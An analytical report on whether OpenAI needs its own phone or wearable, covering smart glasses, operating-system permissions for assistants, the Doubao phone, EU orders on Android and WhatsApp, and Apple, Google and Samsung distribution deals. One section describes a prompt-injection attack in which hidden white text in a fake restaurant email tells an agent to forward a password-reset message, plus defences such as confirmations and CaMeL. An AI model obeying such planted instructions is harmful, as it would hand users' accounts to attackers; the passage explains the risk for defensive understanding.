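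Amazon and Meta have both bought makers of wearable recorders. In July 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, whose wristband then cost $50 plus $19 a month. Meta bought Limitless that December. Limitless stopped selling its pendant and promised to support existing owners for at least another year, a period that has just ended. Amazon and Meta probably wanted the engineers and their experience with constant recording at least as much as the products. Both purchases fit Altman's description of a device that is aware of its owner's whole life. Both products also draw objections from people nearby who don't want to be recorded.

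Meta has since announced a small device of its own, the Muse Charm. Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) describes it as a standalone handheld companion about the size of an Apple Watch. It fits on a keychain, runs a real-time voice model and seems to have a camera, according to Gangwar. Meta gave no price in September and expected to ship it in December. It sounds much like a smaller version of the gadgets that failed in 2024, but with a much better model.

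| Product | Main features | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Adventurer | Camera and audio | Announced in September, from $249 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Audio, no camera | On sale since 13 October, from $349 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Camera, display and wristband | On sale in the US since 2025, $799 at launch |
| Meta Muse Charm | Voice, apparently a camera | Due to ship in December |
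| Google's Android XR glasses | Camera and audio, some with a display | Expected by the end of the year |
| Apple's glasses | Camera and audio, reportedly | Reported for 2027, not announced |
| Bee wristband | Records and transcribes speech | Bought by Amazon in 2025 |
| Limitless pendant | Records and transcribes speech | Withdrawn from sale after Meta's purchase |

### Will worn devices replace the phone?

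In *Qualcomm’s CEO is working with ‘pretty much all’ major AI players*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, thinks the phone is about to lose its place at the center of digital life. Amon argues that an agent is more useful the more it knows about what its owner sees, hears and says, and glasses are close to the eyes, ears and mouth. Someone could look at a restaurant bill and have the agent pay it. Once people work through agents, he argues, their choice of agent will matter more than the operating system or app store. He expects these devices to be unavoidable by 2027 or 2028, with no single winner, because people don't all wear the same things. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly predicted in 2025 that glasses would become the main way people use AI.

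Both men have a commercial interest in their predictions, but the sales figures are a stronger reason to doubt them. Omdia's count for the first half of 2026 is equivalent to 8.4 million glasses a year, far below the 100 million Amon forecast for 2026 or 2027. Christmas will raise the total, but reaching 100 million in 2027 would take about twelve times the first-half rate. At that first-half rate, glasses sell less than 1% as many units as phones, which ship more than a billion a year.

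Amon's own example of an agent replacing apps is a phone. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put its Doubao agent on a handset made by ZTE, where it could move through apps, book tickets and pay. The first batch of about 30,000 sold out. This supports the claim that some people want an agent to operate their apps, but it also suggests that a phone is a good device for one. As Roytburg notes, Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast that OpenAI is preparing a phone also suggests this.

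The evidence doesn't rule out a more modest version of Amon's claim. Most requests might start from glasses or earbuds, while the phone stays in the owner's pocket and supplies the connection, the battery and a good screen when needed. People would own as many phones as before but look at them less. A useful test would be how many tasks people now begin on their glasses instead of on their phones, but neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica has published such data.

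Even this version would leave OpenAI in a difficult position if it made glasses. It would own the camera and microphones, so it could learn much more about the user's day than it does through the ChatGPT app. But its glasses would probably reach the internet, the user's messages and most other apps through a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software. Meta has sold millions of pairs and still depends on those phones. The limits of Meta's glasses without a phone make Kuo's argument that OpenAI needs its own operating system more plausible.

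## What an assistant can do only with control of the operating system

Meta's glasses depend on a phone, and the phone's operating system limits what any outside assistant can do. Apple and Google confine each app to its own storage and stop it from reading or controlling other apps. To get past these limits, an assistant needs a *system permission*, which is a right the operating system grants, such as the right to read the screen. Apple keeps the most useful permissions for Siri, and Google keeps many of them for Gemini.

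### Moving a dinner booking

Suppose someone has booked a table for five at seven o'clock and, walking home from work, wants to move it to eight and tell the four guests. The confirmation is in an iCloud mailbox, the restaurant takes changes on its website, and the guests are in a group chat. With ChatGPT on an iPhone, the job goes roughly like this:

1. The host takes out the phone, unlocks it and opens ChatGPT.
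2. ChatGPT finds the confirmation and checks the calendar. It does this through its iCloud plugins, which work on all plans, free ones included, according to Levytam (2026), in *ChatGPT Adds iCloud Mail and Calendar Support*.
3. An OpenAI agent with its own browser in the cloud changes the booking on the restaurant's website. If the site texts a verification code to the phone, the host has to copy it across, because an iPhone app can't read text messages.
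4. ChatGPT moves the calendar entry and drafts a note to the guests. It could email them without help, but for a group chat the host has to open the conversation and press send.
5. One guest replies that eight is too late. ChatGPT doesn't find out unless the host tells it.

Siri can send the text without the host touching the phone, because it has access to Apple's Messages app.

Starting is easier on an Android phone, where the owner can make ChatGPT the default assistant. It then opens over whatever is on the screen and, if the owner allows it, receives the screen's text and a screenshot. The host could have the group chat open and ask for "an hour later", and ChatGPT could identify the dinner and the guests from the screen. It still couldn't send the message or open the restaurant's app.

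| Permission | ChatGPT on an iPhone | ChatGPT on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word while the phone is locked | No | No |
| Starting from a button | Action button; side button only in Japan | Usually the power button, as default assistant |
| Reading the screen | Only what the owner shares | On request, as default assistant |
| Background listening | Only in a voice chat the owner has started | Only in a voice chat the owner has started |
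| Operating other apps | No | No |

The iPhone's side button normally starts Siri. Apple lets developers offer their own voice app there, but only in Japan and only with Apple's special permission (*Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*). Apple's *Hardware interactions* still listed the same limit in August 2026. Apple presumably made the exception because of a Japanese competition law for smartphone software that took full effect in December 2025. Even in Japan, these apps may not match Siri. Tsai, in *iOS 26.2*, inferred from the documents that recording begins only after the app has opened, so the owner couldn't start talking as soon as they pressed the button.

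An assistant without control of the operating system is even more limited in operating other apps. Developers can describe their apps' actions, such as "change a reservation" in a restaurant app, so that Siri and Apple's Shortcuts app can use them. At Apple's Q&A session on its iOS 27 tools, a developer noted that no command lets one third-party app call another's actions directly. ChatGPT can therefore offer its own actions to Siri but can't use the restaurant app's.

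Apple restricts assistants much less on the Mac than on the iPhone. OpenAI's Codex has been able to click and type in Mac apps since April 2026. In August, OpenAI added a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac's text conversations and send replies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). So the limits on the iPhone are partly Apple's choice, though a phone also holds more sensitive data and goes to more places than a desktop computer.

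### Kuo's case for a phone

Ming-Chi Kuo argued for an OpenAI phone in a post on 26 April 2026. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Phone Built Around AI Agents*. "Users are not trying to use a pile of apps," Kuo wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo; they want to get tasks done. He favors a phone because an agent that does those tasks has to know what the user is doing at that moment. He thinks OpenAI must control both the operating system and the hardware because the agent also has to act across apps.

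The dinner supports him on the operating system. Most of the steps that ChatGPT can't finish fail because Apple or Google withholds a permission.

His claim about hardware is weaker, because an assistant can get system access without its developer building the phone. Google gives Gemini deep access on Android phones that other companies make, and ByteDance got system access for its Doubao agent through an agreement with ZTE. Designing the phone does let a company include a low-power chip that listens for a wake word, reserve memory for a model, and choose a camera for what the AI needs to see. But OpenAI needs the permissions, and owning both the system and the phone is the most secure way to get them, since no partner could later take them back.

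### What OpenAI can do from the cloud

In September, OpenAI also launched Dots, personal agents that need very little from the phone and keep working after their owner closes the chat. Each has a cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. When the owner connects an account, the Dot gets the data from that service's servers without involving the phone's operating system. A Dot could therefore handle the restaurant and the calendar without the host taking out the phone.

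The host can also start the job by text. *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers have been able to message a Dot through iMessage or RCS, the messaging standard on Android, since late October, and that the Dot can send updates unasked. The Dot also supplies a contact card, according to *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* (Voorhees, 2026). An iPhone owner could presumably save the card and ask Siri to text the Dot, and so use Apple's wake word to start OpenAI's agent.

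This arrangement has awkward gaps. The iCloud plugins require an app-specific password, which the owner creates for a single outside service. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots* that a Dot can use the files and apps on a Mac only if the owner grants access and leaves the ChatGPT app open there, and that it can connect to only one Mac at a time. As a clumsy workaround, a host whose Mac is on at home might be able to have ChatGPT send the group message from it.

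Apple may also have made ChatGPT easier to reach through Siri. In March, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let iPhone owners send requests to a chatbot of their choice in iOS 27, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). But passing a question to ChatGPT doesn't by itself give ChatGPT Siri's access to other apps.

These workarounds cover a lot of what people ask an agent to do, but they are much less useful for proactive assistance. Suppose a guest writes in the group chat that their train is an hour late. An assistant that could read the chat might offer to move the booking before the host thought of it. A Dot would not have access to the message. Kuo's argument is strongest for this kind of help, which OpenAI's speaker is reportedly meant to give.

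### What happened to the Doubao phone

On ZTE's Nubia M153 phone, Doubao had the access that ChatGPT lacks, so it could read the screen and tap through other apps. But within days of the launch in December 2025, several of China's most important apps stopped working with Doubao.

When owners had Doubao open WeChat, China's main messaging app, WeChat displayed the message "there is an abnormality in the login environment" and logged them out, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 4 December 2025). Two large banks' apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, were among the others said to block the agent. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, Taobao and Alipay, also reportedly barred or restricted it (Caixin Global, 2025).

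Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting Doubao, and this may be true. Doubao worked by imitating a person's taps, which apps look for because thieves and spammers use software that does the same. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a security specialist featured in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), attributes the warnings and logouts to this imitation.

The banks had a good reason to object. Lawfare reports that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, so they could not know whether a person had approved a transfer. Critics called the agent a "burglar". Its defenders thought the companies were protecting their traffic and data, and Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Security and commercial interests probably both played a part, to different degrees for different apps.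 A bank has to worry about fraud, while a shopping app also loses money if an agent goes straight to the product and skips the advertisements.

ByteDance quickly gave way, saying on 5 December that it would adjust what the assistant could do in certain situations (China Daily, 2025). It later restricted the assistant in finance, gaming and apps that pay out rewards. An agent could otherwise spend all day collecting rewards that the app's owner meant for people.

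In July 2026 ByteDance announced that it would take Doubao's agent features offline because of new Chinese rules on human-like AI services, a week after Alibaba made a similar announcement (Trivium China, *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline*, 2026). It is unclear whether ByteDance's decision applied to the assistant on the phone.

The episode is a serious problem for Kuo's argument. Control of the operating system lets an agent tap the buttons in an app, but the company behind the app can still refuse to serve the agent. OpenAI would be in a weaker position than Apple, because large banks need to support the iPhone but would lose almost nothing by ignoring a new phone with few owners. OpenAI could instead get each company's consent, as it does with its plugins, but those work without an OpenAI phone.

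### When the agent reads something hostile

An agent with wide permissions also creates a new security risk. A language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of tokens, so it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. Attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*, hiding commands in an email, a web page or an image.

In the dinner example, the attacker might send an email that looks like it comes from the restaurant. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to find the latest password-reset message and forward it to another address. The agent can read this line even though the host can't see it. If the agent can read and send the host's mail, it could comply and help the attacker take over another of the host's accounts. An agent that can only change bookings couldn't do this.

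The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" in 2025 for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to outsiders' content, and a way to send information out. A useful phone agent will usually have all three. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

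Kuo expects OpenAI's phone to have security features that isolate processes, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Fast-Tracking AI Phone for 2027 Launch, Says Kuo*. Isolation would stop a malicious app from reading the agent's memory or stealing the keys that authorize payments. It could also confine the agent to one app during a task. But it wouldn't prevent the agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has, because the operating system can't distinguish forwarding a password-reset message from forwarding directions to a restaurant.

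Asking the owner to confirm important actions helps protect against prompt injection. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it acknowledged the risk, required confirmation before consequential actions and trained the agent to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers (iClarified, 2025). But people who see twenty requests a day will start to approve them without reading, and reducing the number of requests gives them fewer chances to catch an attack.

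A stricter approach is to separate reading from acting. In CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model turns the owner's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. A second model extracts facts from the email but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a rule. If a rule lets the message go only to people already invited, the hidden line can't add a recipient. But it could still make the second model report the wrong time, so the host would tell everyone to come at nine.

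If OpenAI owned the operating system, it could protect users better by tracking data from one app to the next and showing a confirmation screen that neither the agent nor another app could imitate. But a Dot is safer in one respect. It starts with an empty computer and can reach only the accounts its owner has connected, so a successful attack would not expose the rest of the phone.

### Europe's order to open Android

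OpenAI may get many of these permissions in Europe without making a device. Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, Google has to give rival services the same access to Android's features as its own. The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants, and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out 11 features in four groups:

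- *Starting the assistant.* Rivals will be able to use the home button and their own wake words, even with the display off.
- *Context.* With the owner's consent, they will have access to data that apps keep on the phone and choose to share, and to live input from the microphone, camera and screen. They will also be able to offer unprompted suggestions.
- *Actions.* They will be able to use App Functions, the commands that Android apps offer to assistants, and Computer Control, which operates an app in a separate virtual window while the owner does something else. They will also be able to change system settings.
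- *Resources.* They will be able to run models on the phone and work in the background on the same terms as Google.

Google has to provide all this for free, including on other manufacturers' phones, and can't require owners to make the rival their default assistant. The deadline is the release of Android 18 or 1 August 2027, whichever comes first. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

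A host in Paris could then say ChatGPT's wake word while the phone is in a bag, and the agent could open the restaurant's app in the background and text the guests. The decision might not prevent another dispute like the one over Doubao. App Functions work only for tasks an app's developer chooses to offer. Computer Control imitates a user, as Doubao did, so a developer who objects may try to detect and block it.

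The Commission published a draft in April. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called it "substantive and well-targeted". The final version gives Google more control by letting it restrict five of the features, including App Functions and Computer Control, to assistants that pass a certification it will run with independent bodies. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.

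Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this change. The five features are roughly the ones that matter most to a rival, and some of the conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can verify. Google may also suspend a certified assistant if Google has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Some kind of check seems reasonable for all assistants because prompt injection is so hard to prevent, but the weakness of this one is that a competitor will largely define it.

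Google has appealed to the EU's General Court. In September it said the order would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open to other services. The order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. The proceedings themselves carry no fines, according to the European Commission (2026), although Google could face a separate case if it doesn't comply.

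If the order stands, OpenAI would get this access at about the time Kuo expects the company's own phone to enter mass production, and on far more phones. The Commission estimates that around 60% of European mobile users have Android. If 350 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people use mobile phones, which is a cautious assumption, about 210 million of them use Android. That is seven times the 30 million phones Kuo thinks OpenAI could ship by the end of 2028, although some of the Android phones will be too old for Android 18 or lack the chip needed for a wake word.

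The order does not cover iPhones, or Android phones outside the EU. The Commission's 2025 decision on how Apple must open iOS dealt with connected products such as headphones and watches, so it could be more useful to an OpenAI wearable than to the ChatGPT app.

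## Reaching users through other companies' products

Unless a regulator forces a platform owner to open its system, a model developer that wants more access than an ordinary app gets has to negotiate with the owner. OpenAI made such a deal with Apple in 2024, and it went badly. Google has deals with Apple and Samsung on very different terms.

### What the two sides exchange

In a distribution deal, one company puts another's assistant or model into its product. The platform owner offers placement, which ranges from an icon on a new phone to being the default assistant that opens when someone holds down a button. The developer usually also wants users' data, or at least a chance to get them to open an account, because account holders can become subscribers. They also have to agree on whose name the user sees and how either company can end the deal.

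The developer may pay the platform owner if the placement brings it profitable customers, or the platform owner may pay the developer if it needs the model. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, according to evidence in the US search-monopoly case. Apple had about 2 billion devices in use at the end of that year, so Google paid roughly $10 per device. Google could afford this because it sells advertisements next to its search results.

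### ChatGPT in Siri

Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2024 and added ChatGPT to Siri that December, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Fortune (2026) explains the deal as a trade in which Apple got cutting-edge AI for an aging Siri and OpenAI got a large partner to keep up its momentum. Once a user had turned the feature on, a request went through these steps:

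1. The user asked Siri for something, such as dinner ideas based on a photo of the refrigerator.
2. If Siri couldn't help, it could offer to ask ChatGPT. The user could also ask for ChatGPT by name.
3. After the user agreed, Apple sent the question and the photo to OpenAI but hid the phone's internet address.
4. ChatGPT's answer appeared inside Siri.

People could use the feature without a ChatGPT account, and Apple said in 2024 that OpenAI would not store their requests. If they linked an account, ChatGPT's usual data policies applied. OpenAI therefore learned little about anyone who wasn't already its customer.

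Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that neither Apple nor OpenAI paid the other. Apple considered exposure to its customers sufficient compensation, and OpenAI hoped some of them would subscribe. OpenAI believed the deal could bring in billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*. At ChatGPT Plus's price of $20 a month, each billion dollars a year would require about 4.2 million extra subscribers, or more after Apple's commission.

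The deal with Apple fell far short of OpenAI's expectations. OpenAI gave its first public account of the results in a court filing on 23 September 2026, reported by the Financial Times. It had expected a "halo effect" from Apple's brand, but a month after the launch it cut its forecast of how many weekly users the feature would add. By summer 2025, it considered the integration "dramatically underperforming". Press accounts of the filing don't give the number of people who used the feature.

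OpenAI put much of the blame on the setup. ChatGPT was off by default, and many people never completed the several steps needed to turn it on, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026). Bloomberg had reported other problems in May. Users had to include the word "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, and the answers contained less information than those in OpenAI's own app, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026). The need to name ChatGPT doesn't quite fit the second step above, in which Siri could suggest ChatGPT itself, but perhaps Siri rarely did.

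Other possible explanations don't involve the setup. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* reports that OpenAI told the court "Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage". Even a prominent place in Apple Intelligence might therefore not have helped ChatGPT much. People who liked ChatGPT could also install the full app for free, and the short answers inside Siri were a worse version of it.

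OpenAI had a motive to make the results look bad. It was defending itself against a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), which claims that the deal illegally shut out other chatbots. The less people used ChatGPT through Siri, the weaker that claim is. But OpenAI says it cut its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued. If that is true, the disappointment was real and not invented for the lawsuit.

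In the lawsuit, Musk's side also claimed that Siri gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of prompts it could use for training, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). OpenAI replied that the feature worked only on the latest iPhones, that users had to opt in, and that it could train on their requests only if they had linked an account. It said the real number was "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of the 1.5 billion daily Siri requests that xAI had cited. Both sides were exaggerating for the court, but OpenAI's conditions do exclude most Siri requests.

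### How relations stood in late 2026

OpenAI asked Apple for two years of exclusivity, but Apple refused, and their contract let Apple add competing products, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026). OpenAI's executives worried that Apple would quickly find another AI partner, according to 凤凰网科技's *关系是这样破裂的* (2026). In 2025, Apple told the court hearing xAI's lawsuit over the deal that it was "widely known" that Apple planned to work with other chatbots, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025).

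The companies held talks in March 2026, but the public version of the filing leaves out some details. By May, OpenAI was considering a letter accusing Apple of breach of contract. Apple filed its trade-secrets suit in July. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

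On 14 September, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss the claims against Apple in their lawsuit, but not those against OpenAI, according to MacRumors' *Musk Drops Apple Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Siri Deal, Keeps Suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to make the terms of the settlement with Apple public.

ChatGPT nevertheless kept its place in Apple's software. iOS 27 has a separate Siri app. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026), written during testing in June, describes how the app uses Siri by default but lets people switch to ChatGPT at any time. This makes ChatGPT more visible than it was under the old handover. But people have less reason to switch, because Siri now answers most of the questions they once needed ChatGPT for.

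### How Apple came to use Gemini

In June 2024 Apple also demonstrated a Siri that would use personal information and act in apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release because the software wasn't reliable enough. It then looked for a stronger model from another company. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, later said that Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing a person close to OpenAI, that OpenAI had deliberately decided the previous autumn not to become Apple's supplier so it could concentrate on its own device. The source had an obvious reason to present a lost contract as a choice.

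Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January 2026 and confirmed some of its terms in a few sentences published by Google (2026). The collaboration will last several years, the next generation of Apple's models will be "based on" Gemini models and Google's cloud technology, and Apple Intelligence will keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of servers designed to keep users' data private. Apple declined to comment on the terms, according to Daring Fireball (2026).

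The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* reports an unconfirmed price of roughly $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model of about 1.2 trillion parameters. If that figure is right, Google paid Apple about 20 times as much in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari as Apple now pays Google for the technology behind Siri. The products are very different, since search brings in advertising revenue and Siri doesn't, but the gap suggests that access to Apple's customers can be worth much more than a good model.

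Apple gave more detail in June, when it introduced Siri AI. Apple now has five models. Two run on the device: the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, and a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers. Apple describes all five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's AI vice president, Amar Subramanya, explains that Apple trained four of the five models on its own data and refined them using Gemini's outputs, a form of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. The fifth, which handles complex reasoning and work with other software, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, says Apple doesn't use the models Google provides to its customers, the Gemini app's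 code or Google Search.

These statements are hard to reconcile with reports that Siri simply runs on Gemini, though both may be partly right. The fifth model could be the large custom one that the press described, and the other four could be Apple's own designs, made with a lot of help from Google. Apple also had a reason to play down Google's part, because it uses privacy to sell the product.

The new Siri has so far shipped only as a beta. Apple released it with iOS 27 on 14 September, according to Pandey (2026). It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and take some actions in apps. Apple (2026) said in June that the new Siri would start in English on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, and would not be available at first on iPhones in the EU or on any device in China.

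Apple's main server model has clearly improved, at least by Apple's own measurements. Apple's graders preferred its text answers to the 2025 version's for 64.7% of prompts and preferred the older version's for 8.7%. Apple didn't publish a comparison with ChatGPT, which would better show whether people still need ChatGPT.

Google gets very little from this deal besides money. Apple says nobody else can see users' requests, and people who talk to Siri don't see Google's name or open a Google account. That makes Google easier to replace than OpenAI was. If Apple switched to another supplier, an iPhone owner might notice only that Siri had become a little better or worse. Apple could probably keep using the models it has already trained, though this depends on a contract that neither company has published.

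The agreement still raised concerns about competition, because Google already controls Android and now also supplies technology for its main alternative. PPC Land reports that the agreement set off an immediate debate, with Musk among the first to respond.

### How WhatsApp closed its doors to chatbots

Apple gave ChatGPT a poor position but never removed it, whereas Meta removed it from WhatsApp. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT there since December 2024 as a contact people could message, using the WhatsApp Business Platform, an interface that lets companies exchange messages with customers.

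In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business platform. From 15 January 2026, AI developers could no longer use it if a general-purpose assistant was the main thing they offered. An airline could still have a chatbot answer questions about its flights. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp. The company said that chatbots were straining its systems and that it had designed the platform for businesses serving their customers.

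OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Users could keep their conversations only by linking a ChatGPT account before the deadline. Fifty million is about 5% of ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users, and many of those people presumably moved to the app. ChatGPT's total audience kept growing afterward. The rule was a greater threat to small developers whose assistants work mainly through messaging services, because their users may have no other way to reach those assistants.

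In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and the European Commission opened an investigation. Brazil's authority also ordered a suspension in January. In March, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a year in Europe if they paid about 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country. At those rates, a conversation with 20 replies would cost OpenAI between €1 and €2.65. A user who pays OpenAI nothing and has one such conversation a week would cost it roughly €4 to €11 a month.

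The Commission decided that the fee was no real improvement on the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp's business interface (New York Statesman, *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*). Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

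Meta said it would appeal, calling the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI can hardly claim to need a free service more than a small hotel does. But unlike the hotel, OpenAI competes with Meta AI, so Meta had an interest in charging it a high price.

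In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Rivals can now use WhatsApp in the EU on the old terms, including free replies to users. But the order is temporary and doesn't help OpenAI in India or the United States. A developer that rebuilds a WhatsApp service might lose it again in 2029 or sooner.

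### Paying to put Gemini on phones

Google can pay phone makers to carry Gemini, and a US court has allowed it to continue. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments for defaults. The remedies, which Mehta set out in September 2025 and completed that December, also cover Gemini because AI assistants increasingly compete with search engines. They last six years and work as follows:

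- Google may pay for Gemini's placement, including as the default.
- It may not stop a partner from also offering a rival assistant.
- It may not require a phone maker to carry Gemini in order to get the Play store or payments for search.
- Agreements that make Gemini or Google's search engine the default can last only one year.

Mehta decided against a total ban on payments because phone makers and browser developers depend on the money, and because well-funded AI companies had already begun to challenge Google. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026. The remedies probably don't affect the Siri agreement much, since Apple pays Google under it and doesn't distribute the Gemini app in return.

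Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in the same case in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. Samsung gets a fixed monthly sum for each device and a share of the Gemini app's advertising revenue. Also in January, Samsung made Gemini the assistant that opens when the owner holds the side button on a Galaxy S25, replacing its own assistant, Bixby.

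Money was probably not the only reason, since Gemini was much better than Bixby and Samsung's phones run Google's Android. But Samsung doesn't want to depend on Google entirely. In February 2026 it announced that its Galaxy S26 phones would also have an assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, with its own wake word, "Hey Plex". Perplexity negotiated with Samsung to get this level of access, which ChatGPT can't get on an ordinary Android phone.

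Google's rivals had a harder time getting distribution deals on phones before the ruling. A Perplexity executive testified that Motorola wanted to make Perplexity's assistant the default on its phones but couldn't because of its contract with Google. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had failed to get a distribution deal with any Android phone maker.

The ruling should make such deals easier, because a phone maker can now accept payments from Google and still offer ChatGPT. OpenAI could also bid every year to be the default. But Google can use its advertising profits to outbid OpenAI, and if OpenAI won, it could lose the position to another company a year later.

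### Can distribution replace a device?

The arrangements differ most in who ends up with the customer.

| Arrangement | Placement | Who pays | Whose customer is the user? | How the arrangement can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Siri | Optional, off by default at launch | Reportedly nobody | Apple's, unless the user links an account | Apple may add rivals |
| Gemini technology in Siri | Inside Apple's default assistant | Apple, reportedly $1 billion a year | Apple's | Multi-year deal; exit terms not public |
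| Gemini on Samsung phones | Default on the side button | Google | Shared by Samsung and Google | US court limits default deals to one year |
| ChatGPT on WhatsApp | A contact the user adds | Nobody before 2026 | Shared by Meta and OpenAI | Meta gave three months' notice of the ban |

ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users are still the best argument for reaching people through other companies' products. OpenAI got most of them through its website and an ordinary app, which cost very little to distribute. An Apple developer account costs $99 a year, plus a commission on subscriptions. Running the model costs about the same whether the question comes from an iPhone or an OpenAI speaker.

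People chose to install ChatGPT, and the one big deal meant to bring in more users failed, so the app's success is not evidence that placement deals work. If anything, it suggests that a good enough assistant doesn't need a special place on the phone, at least while people use it mainly to ask questions.

Google's and Meta's user figures suggest that placement matters. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app in February 2026, up from 450 million in mid-2025. Meta said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, less than two years after its launch. Meta AI owes most of its reach to being built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people can hardly avoid it. Gemini's growth is harder to attribute to placement, because Google also released a very popular image generator in August 2025.

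These numbers aren't directly comparable to ChatGPT's, which count weekly rather than monthly users. A billion weekly users is a considerably larger audience than a billion monthly ones, because a monthly count includes people who used the assistant only once that month, even if they tapped Meta AI's button by accident. Defaults seem very good at getting people to try an assistant, but the figures don't show whether people come to rely on it.

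The main argument against distribution through another company's product is that the platform owner can replace its supplier. The harm depends on whether the supplier has its own relationship with users. Apple could replace Gemini's technology without telling anyone, but it can't do that to the ChatGPT app, whose users have accounts, old conversations and often subscriptions. ChatGPT on WhatsApp was an intermediate case, because people who linked an account in time kept their history and could continue in the ChatGPT app.

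Losing users gradually is a bigger danger for OpenAI. Even if Apple keeps ChatGPT on the iPhone, people could switch to Siri if it is good enough for most questions, because it is already on the phone and opens with a button. In an antitrust case, OpenAI told the court in September that its market share had fallen as Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI's Grok gained users. That claim helps OpenAI's defense, but Gemini's growth makes it plausible. An OpenAI device would protect the company from this loss only among people who buy one. If it sold ten million speakers, about 99% of ChatGPT's current weekly users would still depend on other companies' hardware.

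## What hardware costs and what it can earn

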